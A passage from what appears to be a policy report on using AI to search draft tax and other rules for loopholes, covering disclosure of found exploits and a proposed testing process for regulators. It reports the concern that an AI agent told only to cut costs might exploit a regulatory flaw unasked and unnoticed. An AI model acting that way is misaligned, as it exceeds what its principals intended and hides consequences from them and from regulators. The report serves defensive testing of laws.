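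Judges don't always use this discretion against the taxpayer. Van Durme and colleagues describe the Summa Holdings case, in which the owners of an exporting business combined two tax breaks. One was the Roth IRA, a retirement account with tax-free growth and withdrawals. The other was a type of export company whose commissions Congress had exempted from tax. The owners' Roth IRAs owned such a company. Their business paid it commissions and deducted them, and the profit ended up in the retirement accounts. The IRS argued that the commissions were really dividends, but in 2017 an appeals court allowed the tax savings because Congress had explicitly enacted both tax breaks. When Congress created Roth IRAs in 1997, a search that covered older tax laws as well as the new one might have caught this combination.

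Discretion also takes time and makes the law less predictable for honest taxpayers. Ringe and Folkerts write that courts currently absorb most legal exploits through interpretation, but they worry that AI could produce too many for courts to handle. Some institutions have no judge. Blockchain software, for example, pays a selfish miner automatically, and users can only respond afterwards.

Schneier appears to contradict himself on whether ambiguous rules are harder to exploit. In the Belfer Center essay, he warns that rules open to interpretation have more loopholes. Yet in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), he called ambiguity a "near-term security defense" because an AI system needs precise rules and feedback to learn from. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022) reports a talk in which he made the same point and raised the possibility that AI would overcome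 this limit.

Vague tax rules give taxpayers more to argue about, but they used to make an automated search for schemes difficult because no program could score the results. Language models have weakened that protection, since they can read vague rules and score each other's plans. Courts can still reject a scheme after the fact, and designers should now rely more on that than on the difficulty of the search.

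### Who should learn about an exploit

Tax authorities and tax advisers can use the same search for opposite purposes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues therefore released only five of their 36 reconstructed tax strategies publicly, but shared all 36 with IRS researchers. Ringe and Folkerts published only flaws they believed nobody could use to cause serious harm.

Withholding results makes them harder for other researchers to check, but keeps the reconstructed details out of models' training data, which makes future back-tests more informative. But a list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous in itself. Sadler and Sherburn warn that an AI system or a malicious group could stockpile legal flaws and use them together when the disruption would be greatest.

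A flaw is simpler to disclose when the law is still a draft, because once the drafter has removed it, taxpayers can't exploit it in the new law. Before publishing the flaw, the tester should check that no law already in force contains it.

In 2022, Van Durme and colleagues also proposed making taxpayers report to the IRS any strategy that they or their advisers had found with AI tools not available to the public. American law already requires a report when an adviser sells a strategy in certain ways, such as demanding secrecy or promising a refund if the IRS successfully challenges it. The proposal exempted public tools to spare ordinary legal research, but this exemption now looks too broad because o1-preview, the model that produced the straddle plan, was public. Without the exemption, the rule would cover a lot of routine work, since many lawyers now use AI. A narrower rule could require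 a report whenever someone runs an automated search for tax savings, whichever tool they use.

### What a regulator's test could look like

A regulator that wanted to test a draft rule could proceed as follows:

1. State what the rule is for, and which measurements would show that someone had defeated it.
2. Ask practitioners and several language models which moves the simulator lacks, including combinations with existing law.
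3. Back-test the search on old rules with known loopholes and on newly planted flaws, and record how many it finds.
4. Run the strongest available models from several developers. Tell some agents to look for exploits and give others ordinary goals, and let some see which of their neighbours' plans succeeded.
5. Screen the results with a separate model, then have experts check the plans that would do the most damage.
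6. Patch the rule and search again, while confirming that a set of legitimate plans still works.
7. Repeat the search whenever a much stronger model appears.

Testing agents with ordinary goals addresses the danger that an AI system will exploit a loophole unasked while doing something else. In *AI doesn't have to go rogue to break the world* (2026), adapted from a speech he gave that August, Schneier argues that this is worse than a person telling an AI system to find loopholes, because nobody may ever notice. A company might ask an agent only to reduce its costs and never learn that the savings came from a flaw in a regulation. Testing such agents would show which flaws they are likely to use by accident, and so what the regulator should monitor after the rule takes effect.

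Official bodies have tried parts of this process. In 2000, the FCC's contractor planned to pay people to look for weaknesses in an auction before the real sale. The TUM Legal Tech Group, a university team that works with German ministries, has a project on drafting tax law with AI support, though drafting a law is different from searching it for exploits. None of the researchers who built the AI searches reports that a government body routinely runs one on its draft rules. A tax authority that ran one would have good reason to keep the results secret until it closed the loopholes.
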